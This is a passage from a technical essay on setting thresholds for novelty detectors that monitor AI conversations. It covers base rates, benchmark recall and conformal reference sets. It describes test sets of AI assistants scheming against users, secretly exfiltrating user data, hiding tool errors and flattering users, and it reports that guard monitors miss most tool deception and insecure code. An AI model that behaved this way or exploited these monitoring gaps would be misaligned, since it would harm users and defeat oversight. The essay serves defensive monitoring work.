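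Precision never exceeds one in 1,001 in this table. The service has 10,000 benign novel conversations for every 10 true anomalies, and the table assumes that both groups have the same distribution of scores, so raising the threshold removes the same fraction of each. If true anomalies tend to score higher than benign novelty, a stricter threshold improves precision. But they could easily score lower, since a hidden tool failure in English may get a lower score than a joke in Swahili. If their average is low enough that recall is 20% at a threshold of 4.25, with the same standard deviation, then raising the threshold to 5.39 lowers recall to about 2.4% and precision from one in 3,100 to about one in 5,400.

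Before tightening a threshold, a service needs to know which kind of false alarm it mostly gets. Erbacher complains that papers on intrusion research usually report how many false positives there were but not what they were. He points out that nobody has validated some researchers' claim that analysts can dismiss most false positives at a glance. He wants researchers to study false positives as closely as detected attacks, including how alike they are and how easily a later step could remove them. This would be especially useful for benign novelty. If 3,000 of the 5,000 daily flags came from customers who had just started writing in Swahili, one decision about Swahili could resolve all 3,000, whereas false alarms on familiar inputs may have nothing in common.

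### An unknown base rate

The figure of 10 true anomalies a day is invented, and the operators of a real service would not know their true figure. Axelsson had the same difficulty and called his probabilities "subjective". The next table varies the number a hundredfold, keeps the recall values assumed earlier and ignores benign novelty.

| True anomalies a day | Precision at 1% false alarms | Precision at 0.012% | Precision at 0.00005% | Reading time per find at 0.012% |
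|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 222,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 11 | 700 hours |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 2 | 70 hours |
| 100 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 61 | 10 in 11 | 7 hours |

Several decisions are the same in every row. The 1% threshold is unusable whether the service has 1 true anomaly a day or 100. At these base rates, false alarms determine the size of the queue, so a service can plan its staffing without knowing how many true anomalies there are. It also shouldn't suspend an account based on a novelty flag alone. Even in the most favourable row, 60 of every 61 suspensions would be mistakes at the threshold whose flags the team can review.

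The base rate also doesn't affect the choice between two detectors, because the one with the higher ratio of recall to false alarms has the higher precision at any base rate. If both produce the same number of false alarms, the one with the higher recall is more precise.

Whether the reviews are worth paying for depends on the base rate. The 20 full-time reviewers together read for 140 hours a day. At 700 hours per find, they would catch one true anomaly per five-day week. At 7 hours per find, they would catch 20 a day. A service might reasonably close the programme in the first case and expand it in the second.

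The team can soon tell which case applies by reviewing the flags, provided reviewers recognise a true anomaly when they read one. Over five working days at the 0.012% threshold, the team would expect to find 1 true anomaly in the top row's case, 10 in the middle row's and 100 in the bottom row's. A single day is too short to tell, because even in the middle row's case, with an average of two finds a day, about one day in seven would have none by chance.

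However, the number of true anomalies found in review doesn't determine the base rate. Finding two a day could mean that there are 10 a day and recall is 20%, or that there are 100 a day and recall is 2%. The reviews measure only $bR$, the product of the base rate and recall. To estimate the two separately, someone has to review conversations that the detector did not flag.

Unflagged conversations can give false comfort. Axelsson noted that when intrusions are rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, whatever the detection rate. At the invented service, a detector with 20% recall misses eight of the ten true anomalies, yet 99.99992% of the conversations it leaves unflagged are not true anomalies. With no detector at all, the figure would be 99.9999%.

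### Precision in tests and in live use

Developers usually measure precision first on a prepared test set, where harmful examples are far more common than in live traffic. In *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, Stamp (2022) trained classifiers to recognise malicious commands to programs that come with Windows. Attackers use these programs because antivirus software trusts them. The classifiers' average precision in testing was 99.8%, but on a live stream of commands from many client machines they raised far more false alarms than expected. Stamp attributed this to the base rate and advised against sending such detections straight to analysts as alerts, at least without filtering them first.

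Suppose a detector reaches 99.8% precision on a test set that is half malicious. The odds that an alarm is real are then 499 to 1, which is also the detector's ratio $R/F$. If one live command in 10,000 is malicious, the odds formula gives 499 to 9,999, or about one real alarm in 21. At one in a million, about one alarm in 2,000 is real.

That conversion is valid only if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same in live use. Live traffic contains harmless commands unlike anything in the test set, so the false-alarm rate may rise. Stamp's explanation could therefore be right but account for only some of the extra alarms.

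In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document describing how a model works and how well it performs, for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Unlike a novelty detector, this classifier learns from labelled examples of the harm it looks for. The card separates offline from online evaluation and has a section on how to understand online precision. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that, in tests on human-reviewed production images, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's flags as new abuse material.

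OpenAI also estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, attributes this estimate to early internal evaluations and adds that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The second figure follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1.9. This is a large gain for a review team, which would check about half as many images with little or no loss of recall.

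The 72% precision is harder to apply to another service. It was measured on images that people had reviewed, and if an earlier filter had selected those images as suspicious, abuse would have been much more common among them than among all uploads. A hypothetical classifier that catches 80% of abusive images and wrongly flags 1% of the others reaches 72% precision when about one image in 32 is abusive. If one in 100,000 is abusive and the threshold stays the same, one flag in 1,250 is correct.

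Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcome the card because such performance figures help organisations decide where to set thresholds and when to bring in human reviewers. Recall and the false-alarm rate are the more useful figures for this, since an organisation can combine them with an estimate of its own base rate to estimate precision. It would then need to review a sample of flags from its own traffic to check that estimate.

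## What novelty scores catch at strict thresholds

The invented service's precision depended on assuming that recall was 45% at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 20% at 0.012%, the rate its reviewers can handle. Results on MOOD, the benchmark that contains the failed playlist call, suggest that the 45% is much too high. MOOD's safe test set is too small to check the 20%, but its results get worse as the threshold gets stricter.

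### Seven failures kept out of training

Commercial guard models are trained on so many kinds of misbehaviour that researchers struggle to find one the models haven't seen, and any failure they publish is likely to end up in the next model's training data. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own guard models on a restricted dataset. They took user prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with AI assistants, and had a language model answer them with different degrees of harmful intent. A second model scored the harm in each answer, and the researchers used the scores to sort 85,164 conversations into safe and unsafe.

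Seven kinds of failure were kept for testing. Four have prompts unlike those in training. Jailbreaks disguise a harmful request. In the "missing tools" set, the assistant invents tools or hides errors, as in the playlist example. In the "hidden tool calls" set, it secretly does something the user didn't ask for. For example, when a user asks whether 17 is prime, the assistant emails out the user's profile and conversation log before answering. In the "insecure code" set, it answers programming questions with vulnerable code, such as a web page that inserts text from its URL directly into a database command.

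The remaining sets pair familiar prompts with new kinds of reply. In "scheming", the assistant plans to harm users while avoiding detection. In "extreme sycophancy", it flatters users instead of telling them the truth. In "controlling", it steers them into behaviour that hurts them.

To confirm that each held-out failure was absent from the guard model's training data, a judge model searched samples of that data. It flagged matches in 0.3% to 7.8% of conversations, but Feng and colleagues attribute most of these to mistakes by the judge. The highest rate was for controlling replies. The guard model also catches these far more often than any other held-out failure, so they may be more familiar to it than the rest.

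### Adding the distance to the guard score

MOOD doesn't test a novelty flag as a separate alarm. It adds the novelty score to the guard model's own score and applies one threshold to the sum:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{novelty}}(x)$$

The guard score rises with the estimated probability that a conversation is unsafe. The weight $\lambda$ is needed because Mahalanobis distances are much larger than guard scores. Feng and colleagues use the largest $\lambda$ that doesn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. They don't tune it on the held-out failures, since a developer wouldn't have those. They then set the threshold so that 1% of the 2,160 safe test conversations, or about 22, exceed it.

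Adding the scores has a drawback that a small invented example shows. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the threshold on the sum is 5.

| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Sum | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −5 | 70 | 2.0 | No |
| Jailbreak | −1 | 75 | 6.5 | Yes |
| Hidden tool failure | −6 | 85 | 2.5 | No |

The tool failure is the strangest of the three, but it isn't flagged because the guard model's confident "safe" score offsets its distance. The jailbreak is less strange but is flagged because the guard model's score was already uncertain. Adding the two scores therefore works best on failures where the guard model is uncertain, and worst on its confident mistakes, which are the main reason for having a novelty flag. A separate novelty flag would avoid this problem, but it would also flag every harmless conversation that is equally strange.

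### Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate

The main results are for guard models built from Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model from Google. The last column adds both perplexity and the Mahalanobis distance.

| Test set | Conversations | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 784 | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 583 | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
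| Missing tools | 1,458 | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 1,488 | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 1,998 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 1,006 | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 2,203 | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 1,499 | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven held-out sets | | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

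The published average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, which are not novel. Without them, the guard model alone catches 31.3% of the failures. Adding the distance score raises recall by 6.8 points, about a tenth of the 68.7% that the guard model missed. Because true anomalies are inputs that the monitor gets wrong, a tenth is the more relevant figure for a novelty flag, and it is far below the assumed 45%. A novelty flag with its own false-alarm allowance might do better, because in MOOD the two scores share a single allowance of 1%.

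Adding the distance raised the published average by 2.6 to 7.6 points in all six guard models tested, which were built from three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with both novelty scores reached 36.7%, slightly more than the 36.0% of a guard model about 20 times its size. This makes the scores a cheap improvement for a company that can't afford a large monitor.

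Two other approaches did worse. An ensemble of five guard models, which flags a conversation if any member gives it a high score, averaged 37.1% recall because the five nearly always agreed. Feng and colleagues also trained a model to follow instructions and prompted it to rate its own certainty. This added 2.4 points to the guard model's recall, less than half of what the distance added.

### Why tool deception and insecure code get through

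A detector that flagged 1% of all conversations at random would catch about 1% of each kind of failure. With the distance added, the monitor catches about 36 of the 1,998 insecure code conversations (1.8%), while random flagging would catch about 20. With perplexity added too, recall on both insecure code and missing tools is below 1%.

To see why the distance helps some sets more than others, Feng and colleagues used principal component analysis to plot the activations of their largest Qwen guard model along the few directions in which they vary most. Familiar conversations lie mostly along one line that runs from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies lie along the same line, so the distance adds relatively little to what the guard model already detects. The tool and code conversations lie further from it, and their recall rises most in relative terms.

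However, those relative gains start from recall near zero. In that model, recall rises from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code and from 0.6% to 3.6% on missing tools. The plot helps explain where a distance adds to the guard model, but more than 96% of these failures still go undetected. Part of the reason may be that the monitors lose information in training, as Feng and colleagues suspect of theirs. The cancellation in the invented example could also contribute, because a guard model trained only on honest tool calls may confidently classify a dishonest one as safe.

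Perplexity has a different weakness because the detector averages it over all the tokens in a conversation. A flattering reply raises the average because it contains many unlikely words, but tool deception may involve only a few. In one test conversation, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a function that calculates mortgage payments. If 10 tokens in a 500-token conversation like this have a perplexity of 200 and the other 490 have a perplexity of 5, the average is 8.9. A conversation with slightly unusual wording throughout could easily match that.

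Training on related failures improved detection of tool deception more than any novelty score did. When Feng and colleagues added the hidden tool calls to the guard model's training data, its recall on missing tools rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. Training on all six other held-out sets raised recall on scheming from 37.1% to 81.6%, but recall on insecure code reached only 1.9%. Developers who can foresee roughly what will go wrong should start with more training examples. Neither training on related failures nor novelty scores helped much with insecure code, which had no close relative among the other sets.

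### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The Mahalanobis distance was far more sensitive to a change of language. At the same 1% threshold, the guard model alone flagged none of MOOD's 500 harmless Swahili conversations. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%. Adding the Mahalanobis distance instead raised it to 98.4%, even though that monitor passed 98% of insecure code.

Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data they used to fit the distance. The share of Swahili conversations flagged fell to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%.

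Twenty examples among tens of thousands can have this effect, probably because the covariance matrix gives extreme points a lot of weight. Suppose familiar conversations have a variance of 1 in some direction and Swahili ones lie 100 units away. If 20 of 50,000 reference conversations are in Swahili, they add about (20/50,000) × 100², or 4, to the variance. The standard deviation rises from 1 to 2.24, so the Swahili conversations are 45 standard deviations away instead of 100.

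If 10,000 of the invented service's daily conversations were in Swahili, a threshold like MOOD's would flag about 9,840 of them without the 20 examples and 760 with them. Those 760 flags would still take up most of the team's 1,200 reviews, and other languages would probably need examples of their own. MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations, so the test can't show whether adding the 20 examples to the reference set makes such conversations easier to miss.

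### Below 1%

The paper's appendix gives average recall at three false-alarm rates, again for Gemma 2 9B and including the familiar unsafe set.

| False-alarm rate | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44.1% | 48.2% | 56.3% | 50.2% |
| 1% | 38.8% | 43.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% |
| 0.5% | 33.7% | 36.0% | 34.9% | 35.5% |

The distance adds 12.2 points at 2%, 4.3 points at 1% and only 1.2 points at 0.5%. The 1% figures for the two combinations that use the distance are slightly lower here than in the main results (44.8% and 45.7%), so a difference of one or two points means little, and the distance has no clear benefit at 0.5%. Feng and colleagues chose the weight $\lambda$ for a 1% rate, and choosing it for 0.5% might recover some of the lost benefit.

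The hypothetical service needs a false positive rate of 0.012%, about 40 times stricter than 0.5%. The test set is too small to measure that rate, because 0.012% of its 2,160 safe conversations is 0.26 of a conversation. The lowest nonzero rate it can measure is one in 2,160, or 0.046%, which would mean about 4,600 flags a day for the service.

Setting the threshold just above the highest of the 2,160 scores doesn't solve the problem, even if live traffic resembles the test set perfectly. The chance that a share greater than $p$ of future conversations exceeds the highest of $n$ scores is

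$$(1-p)^n$$

When $p$ is 0.14%, there is still a 5% chance of seeing no flags in a test with $n = 2{,}160$. The threshold that flagged nothing in testing could therefore produce 13,900 flags a day in live use, nearly 12 times what the team can read.

MOOD's results still set upper limits, because a stricter threshold can't raise a given score's recall. At 0.012%, the combined score for Gemma 2 9B would catch at most 1.8% of the insecure code and 2.7% of the missing-tool failures, and probably much less.

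### What averaging over tokens hides

Distance-based detectors can also miss a diluted signal like the one in the pizza conversation. Many of them average the activations over all tokens before computing a distance. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows with a toy example how this averaging can hide an anomaly completely.

Each text in the example has two tokens, and each token has two activations. In a familiar text, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1), so their average is near (0, 0). In an anomalous text, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Their average is also near (0, 0), although neither token is close to any token in a familiar text. No distance computed from the averages can separate the two groups.

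AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. The detector learns a set of query vectors from familiar texts, and each query gives more weight to the tokens that match it. For a query $w$, token $z_i$ receives the weight

$$\frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot z_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\, w\cdot z_j}}$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the best match dominates. Take $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$. In a familiar text, the products $w\cdot z$ are 2 and −2, so the first token gets 98.2% of the weight. The weighted average is (0.96, 0.96), and its product with $w$ is 1.93. In an anomalous text, both products are 0, the tokens get equal weight and the result is 0. The squared difference of 3.7 now separates texts that looked identical. When $\beta$ is 0, all tokens count equally and, with enough queries, the method reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

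The test used a model that summarises BBC news articles. Other texts, such as Reddit posts and articles from other publishers, served as anomalies. With a threshold that flags 5% of familiar articles, the Mahalanobis distance on averaged activations missed 39.7% of the anomalies on average. The best existing method missed 27.8%, and AP-OOD missed 4.7%. The improvement was greatest for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which are similar to BBC news. The Mahalanobis distance missed 92.2% of these, and AP-OOD missed 12.9%.

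On English-to-French translation, the best existing method missed 77.1% and AP-OOD still missed 70.4%. Hofmann and colleagues say it is unclear how well results on particular datasets predict a detector's general ability.

In MOOD, Feng and colleagues found that adding the distance raised average recall only from 38.8% to 39.3% when they averaged the guard model's activations over all tokens, but to 44.8% when they used the last token alone. They suggest that the last token works better because the guard model learns to produce its verdict there, drawing on everything before it. A learned weighting of the tokens might improve on both methods, especially for tool deception, where the evidence may be in a few tokens in the middle of a conversation.

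### A detector that learns only from safe prompts

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, report much stronger results for T3, a detector that learns only from safe prompts. Three text-embedding models each turn a prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. T3 then computes four measures of how well the prompt fits among about 40,000 safe ones. Two depend on whether the prompt falls within the neighbourhoods of safe prompts, and two on whether safe prompts fall within its neighbourhood. A statistical model of these measures, fitted to safe prompts, produces the final score.

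The paper's main metric is the share of safe prompts that T3 flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful ones. With one of the two statistical models, this share ranges from 2% to 19% on six collections of toxic or hateful text and from 17% to 88% on six collections of attacks and harmful requests.

The published rates are probably the reverse, the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it flags 5% of safe ones. In the smallest test, with 46 attack prompts and 250 safe ones, the rate is 4.35%, which is 2 of the 46 attacks. No whole number of safe prompts gives that rate, since 10 of 250 is 4.0% and 11 is 4.4%. In another test, with 600 toxic prompts and 1,500 safe ones, the rate is 22.17%, which is 133 of the 600 and again matches no whole number of the 1,500.

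On that reading, they are directly comparable with the AP-OOD results. They can also be compared with the image detectors on the OpenOOD benchmark that Vishwakarma and colleagues cited in 2024 as evidence that the usual thresholds worked poorly.

| Test | Familiar inputs flagged | Anomalies missed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenOOD, image detectors | 5% | 60–96% |
| AP-OOD, summarisation | 5% | 4.7% on average |
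| AP-OOD, translation | 5% | 70.4% on average |
| T3, toxic text (probable reading) | 5% | 2–19% |
| T3, attacks and harmful requests (probable reading) | 5% | 17–88% |
| MOOD, guard model with distance | 1% | 61.9% on average |

Text detectors now do well on some tasks where the anomalies are a clearly different kind of text. But flagging 5% is hundreds of times the rate that the invented service's reviewers can handle, and none of these figures shows how many anomalies would exceed a threshold strict enough for those reviewers to keep up. If the paper's definition of its T3 figures is right, the best of them still means flagging 2% of safe prompts, or 200,000 a day.

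T3's results may also depend on the makeup of the test batch, because T3 uses the other prompts in the batch to set the size of each prompt's neighbourhood. Harmful prompts that resemble each other have small neighbourhoods containing few safe prompts, which makes the harmful prompts look anomalous. In live traffic, where one conversation in a million is a true anomaly, the anomaly's nearest neighbours in the batch would nearly all be ordinary, so its neighbourhood would be larger and more likely to contain safe prompts. When Ganguly and colleagues removed the two measures that depend on the batch, the error rate on four benchmarks rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%.

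They also report stable results in more than 14 languages for a detector trained on English. All the test prompts in the other languages were harmful, so a detector that flagged everything not in English could have scored just as well. MOOD's Swahili conversations test the opposite case, and the Mahalanobis distance failed on them until it had examples.

Detection also depends on the safe data. Ganguly and colleagues used the preferred replies in a version of HH-RLHF as safe examples. These replies already contained profanity and often differed from the rejected ones by only a few words, and T3 and every other method did little better than guessing.

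### Scores that rank anomalies as ordinary

Ranking texts by their distance from ordinary examples can also do worse than guessing. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, studied nine measures of how a small language model's activations change from layer to layer as it reads a text. Using these measures, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples ranked a hateful tweet above an ordinary one 64.4% of the time. Distance from ordinary tweets, computed from the same measures, did so 44.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On toxic conversations the figures were 65.6% and 45.7%, although the 45.7% is too uncertain to rule out guessing.

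Saghir compared only texts of similar length, because length can make a detector look better than it is. One existing score ranked spam above normal messages 91.9% of the time, but only 53.0% when the texts were of similar length.

The backward ranking occurs because the hateful tweets, though centred farther from the reference data than ordinary tweets are, vary less among themselves. For any group of inputs,

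$$\text{average squared distance} = (\text{distance of the group's centre})^2 + \text{spread around that centre}$$

Suppose familiar inputs are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and anomalies are centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.7. The average squared distance from 0 is 1 for familiar inputs and 0.25 + 0.49, or 0.74, for anomalies.

A strict threshold makes this worse. If familiar inputs and anomalies both follow bell curves, 0.012% of familiar inputs lie more than 3.85 from the centre of the reference data. Anomalies are less than a hundredth as likely to lie that far out, so reviewers would find fewer anomalies among the flagged inputs than in an equally large random sample of traffic.

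Saghir found the same reversal in a separate set of toxic comments and in ironic tweets, but not in jailbreaks or spam. When he gave both groups the same spread, the ranking of hateful tweets improved to 54.5%, but that of spam fell from 74.2% to 63.6%. This adjustment needs labels for the anomalies, so it couldn't correct a live detector. The experiments used only 200 to 250 reference examples per task, and a larger reference set might give different rankings.

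Ganguly and colleagues found reversals on a larger scale when they tested the plain Mahalanobis distance on text embeddings, with tens of thousands of safe prompts as the reference. On five of their six collections of attacks and harmful requests, it ranked harmful prompts above safe ones less than half the time, and in the worst case 22% of the time.

A service should therefore check whether its score ranks known failures high or low before it sends the top of the list to reviewers. It should also check how many failures the score catches at the strict threshold, because a score can rank well overall and still catch nothing there, as Gao found for monitors of AI agents. Even a score that passes both checks gives little protection against behaviour adapted to look ordinary.

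## Setting a threshold from ordinary traffic

A permitted flag rate becomes a threshold once a team knows how ordinary conversations score. The team learns this from a reference set, a collection of inputs that it presumes to be ordinary. The procedure is short:

1. Collect conversations that played no part in fitting the monitor or the novelty score.
2. Compute one score per review unit. An agent's task gets the highest score among its steps, which accounts for the extra chances of a false alarm in a long task.
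3. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
4. Take the score that leaves the permitted share above it.

With a million reference conversations and a permitted rate of 0.012%, 120 scores should lie above the threshold, so the threshold is the 121st highest score. The detector flags a new conversation only if its score is strictly higher than the threshold.

Setting a low flag rate also requires fine-grained scores. In Blakely's industrial tests, one detector produced only about 11 distinct scores for some 11,500 normal readings. Moving its threshold past one of those scores flags or unflags every reading that shares it, so a rate as low as 0.012% may be impossible to set.

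### Why training data makes a poor reference set

The conversations used to fit the novelty score are the easiest to find, but they lie closer to the centre of the cloud than new conversations do, because the fit adapted to them. For a Mahalanobis distance fitted to $n$ conversations with $d$ activations each, the average squared distance of new conversations is larger by a factor of about

$$\frac{n}{n-d}$$

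Suppose $n$ is 50,000, $d$ is 3,600 and the activations follow a perfect bell curve. The typical distance is 60 for the fitted conversations and 62.3 for new ones. Individual distances vary by only about 0.7, so a threshold set to flag 0.012% of the fitted conversations would flag more than a third of new ones. Real distances vary much more, so the error is smaller, but the threshold still flags too many new conversations.

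Asadi (2026), in *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, measured how far the false-alarm rates from such thresholds were from their target. Asadi fitted a mixture of bell curves to seven public datasets, set thresholds on the training scores and counted false alarms on held-out data. With a target of 0.1%, the five datasets with 3 to 16 measurements per item had false-alarm rates between 0.01% and 0.16%. The rate was 0.38% for the dataset with 36 measurements and 1.21%, twelve times the target, for the one with 64. Asadi attributes the increase to the difficulty of estimating densities in many dimensions, and a monitor's activations have thousands of dimensions.

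Holding some training conversations out of the fit removes this error, but the held-out conversations still come from the training data. Live traffic also contains harmless conversations of unfamiliar kinds. In Feng and colleagues' tests, nearly all the harmless Swahili conversations exceeded a threshold based on familiar conversations.

In the earlier example with 10,000 benign novel conversations a day, a threshold of 4.25, based on familiar conversations, produces 6,200 flags, but the team can read only 1,200. If the team uses a day of live traffic as its reference set instead, the sorted scores already include the benign novel conversations. The threshold that leaves 0.012% of scores above it is then 5.43, which produces 1,200 flags. Recall falls from 50% to 12%, but the team finds 1.2 true anomalies a day, compared with about 1.0 if it read 1,200 of the 6,200 flags at random.

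A reference set should therefore include rare kinds of ordinary traffic in their natural proportions. Blakely followed the same principle at the sodium test loop, where 96.4% of the record's segments showed steady operation. Blakely trained the detectors on the whole record because a detector that learns only the most common regime flags the rarer ones. Such a detector would also seem to detect any attack that occurred during an unusual but harmless period. For a language-model service, this suggests sampling at least a full week, so that the set includes weekends and overnight batch jobs.

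### Unnoticed anomalies in the reference set

Nobody has checked live traffic, so it may contain true anomalies. Any that score high take up places at the top of the sorted list and push the threshold up.

True anomalies in the reference set hardly matter at the usual base rate, because ten among 10 million conversations can move the threshold by at most ten places out of 1,200. An attack wave can move it much further. Suppose the team collects its reference set on a day with 5,000 true anomalies, 20% of which exceed the usual threshold of 4.25. In the toy example without benign novelty, the threshold rises to about 4.47. On the next ordinary day, the detector raises only about 470 flags, which leaves more than 700 reviews unused, and recall is 15% instead of 20%.

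Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured this effect and tested ways to clean the reference set. In the experiments below, ordinary images came from one collection and outliers from six others. The target false-alarm rate was 1%, and recall is given relative to recall with the uncleaned set.

| Outliers in the reference set | False alarms, uncleaned | Recall with a perfectly clean set | False alarms after deleting the top scores | False alarms after labelling the top 50 | Recall after labelling the top 50 |
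|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.17 times | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.17 times |
| 3% | 0.5% | 1.55 times | 2.7% | 1.0% | 1.52 times |
| 5% | 0.4% | 1.96 times | 3.6% | 0.8% | 1.79 times |

When 5% of the images used to set the threshold were outliers, recall was about half that of a clean set. Deleting the highest-scoring images without checking them also removed ordinary ones, so the threshold fell too far and false alarms reached up to 3.6 times the target. Having a person label the 50 highest-scoring images and removing only the confirmed outliers recovered most of the lost recall without exceeding the false-alarm target.

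Bashari and colleagues prove that this selective labelling keeps the false-alarm rate close to its target if the number of labels is at most $\alpha(n+1)$, where $\alpha$ is the target rate and $n$ is the size of the reference set. If the reference set is a day's traffic at the invented service, the limit is 0.00012 × 10,000,001, or 1,200 labels, which is one day of reviews. The reviewers should remove only true anomalies from the reference set. Benign novelty should stay because more of it will arrive tomorrow and take up reviews.

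The proof that contamination is merely wasteful assumes that outliers usually score higher than ordinary inputs. Saghir's backward rankings of hateful tweets show that outliers sometimes score lower. When they do, they add low scores to the list, which makes the threshold slightly too low.

### Conformal p-values

Sorting reference scores also gives every new conversation a number that is easier to interpret than a raw distance. Its conformal p-value is its rank among the reference scores, written as a fraction:

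$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference scores at least as high}}{n+1}$$

If 3 of 9,999 reference conversations score at least as high as a new conversation, the new conversation's p-value is 4 in 10,000, or 0.04%. If none do, it is 0.01%. A detector with a permitted rate of $\alpha$ flags every conversation whose p-value is at most $\alpha$. In this example, it flags only conversations that score higher than every reference conversation.

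The guarantee holds because, if the new conversation comes from the same source as the reference set, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks. The chance that its p-value is $\alpha$ or less is therefore at most $\alpha$. This is true however the scores are distributed, even if they catch no anomalies.

When true anomalies are one in a million, nearly all conversations with a p-value of 0.01% are still harmless, so the p-value isn't the chance that a conversation is ordinary.

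With $n$ reference conversations, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a rate of 0.012% needs at least 8,333 of them. Bashari and colleagues ran into this limit when they used their 50 labels to build a small, clean reference set instead of cleaning a large one. The small set's smallest possible p-value was about 2%, so the detector could never flag anything at a 1% target.

### When the guarantee holds only on average

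Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this guarantee is an average over all the reference sets a team might have drawn, so it may not hold for the one set the team has.

If many services like the invented one each set the threshold at the highest score among their own 8,333 reference conversations, their average flag rate is 0.012%. But the chance that a service's rate exceeds $r$ is $(1-r)^{8333}$, so 37% of the services flag more than 0.012% of their conversations, and 5% flag more than 0.036%, or 3,600 a day. A service with a high rate keeps it until it replaces its reference set.

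Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, found the same in a simulation. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each and set a threshold for each dataset that at most 5% of the ordinary points exceeded. Only about half of the thresholds had an actual false-alarm rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several subsets of the data, did no better.

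Using one reference set also makes the p-values of different conversations dependent on each other. This distorts the false alarm rate when a team pools the p-values to test whether a batch contains any anomalies. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a common way to combine p-values, raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5% when the batch is large and three times the size of the reference set.

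### A bound for one reference set

Tong and colleagues replace the average with a promise about the team's own threshold. The chance that its true false-alarm rate exceeds $\alpha$ should be at most $\delta$, for instance 5%. If the threshold is the $k$-th lowest of $n$ independent reference scores, that chance is at most

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^j\alpha^{n-j}$$

The sum is the probability that at least $k$ of the $n$ scores fall in the lower $1-\alpha$ of the distribution. At the highest score, $k = n$ and only $(1-\alpha)^n$ remains. Setting this to at most $\delta$ gives the smallest usable reference set:

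$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Establishing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 10% requires at least 29 independent units of ordinary traffic. A limit of 5% requires 59, a limit of 1% requires 299, and the invented service's limit of 0.012% requires 24,963. If a threshold set at the highest score in the sample cannot meet the limit, no lower threshold can (*Neyman-Pearson classification*, 2018).

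A reference set of the minimum size is enough to set a threshold, but it leaves most of the team's review capacity unused. The next table applies the bound to larger reference sets drawn from the hypothetical service's live traffic, with a limit of 1,200 flags a day.

| Independent reference conversations | Threshold allowed by the bound | Expected flags a day |
|---|---|---|
| 24,963 | Highest score | 400 |
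| 100,000 | 7th highest | 700 |
| 1 million | 102nd highest | 1,020 |
| 10 million | 1,143rd highest | 1,143 |

With a full day of traffic, the higher confidence reduces the number of flags by only 57 a day if the conversations are independent. They usually aren't, since users copy prompts from one another and one customer's software may send thousands of nearly identical requests. The bursty service described earlier had a standard deviation of 300 flags a day, compared with about 35 if its conversations had been independent. Its variance was therefore 75 times as large, roughly as if flags came in groups of 75. By this rough measure, 10 million conversations carry as much information as 133,000 independent ones, and the bound allows about 750 flags a day. Using a month of traffic would raise this to about 1,100, though the oldest conversations may no longer resemble current ones.

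### Extrapolating beyond the reference scores

A new product or a rare language may have far fewer than 25,000 conversations. Extreme value theory is a way to estimate a strict threshold from a small set. Statisticians developed it further after a 1953 North Sea storm flooded the Netherlands, to work out how high a dike must be for waves to almost never exceed it.

Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, apply it to anomaly detection. They use the result that, for most distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high level $t$ approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution:

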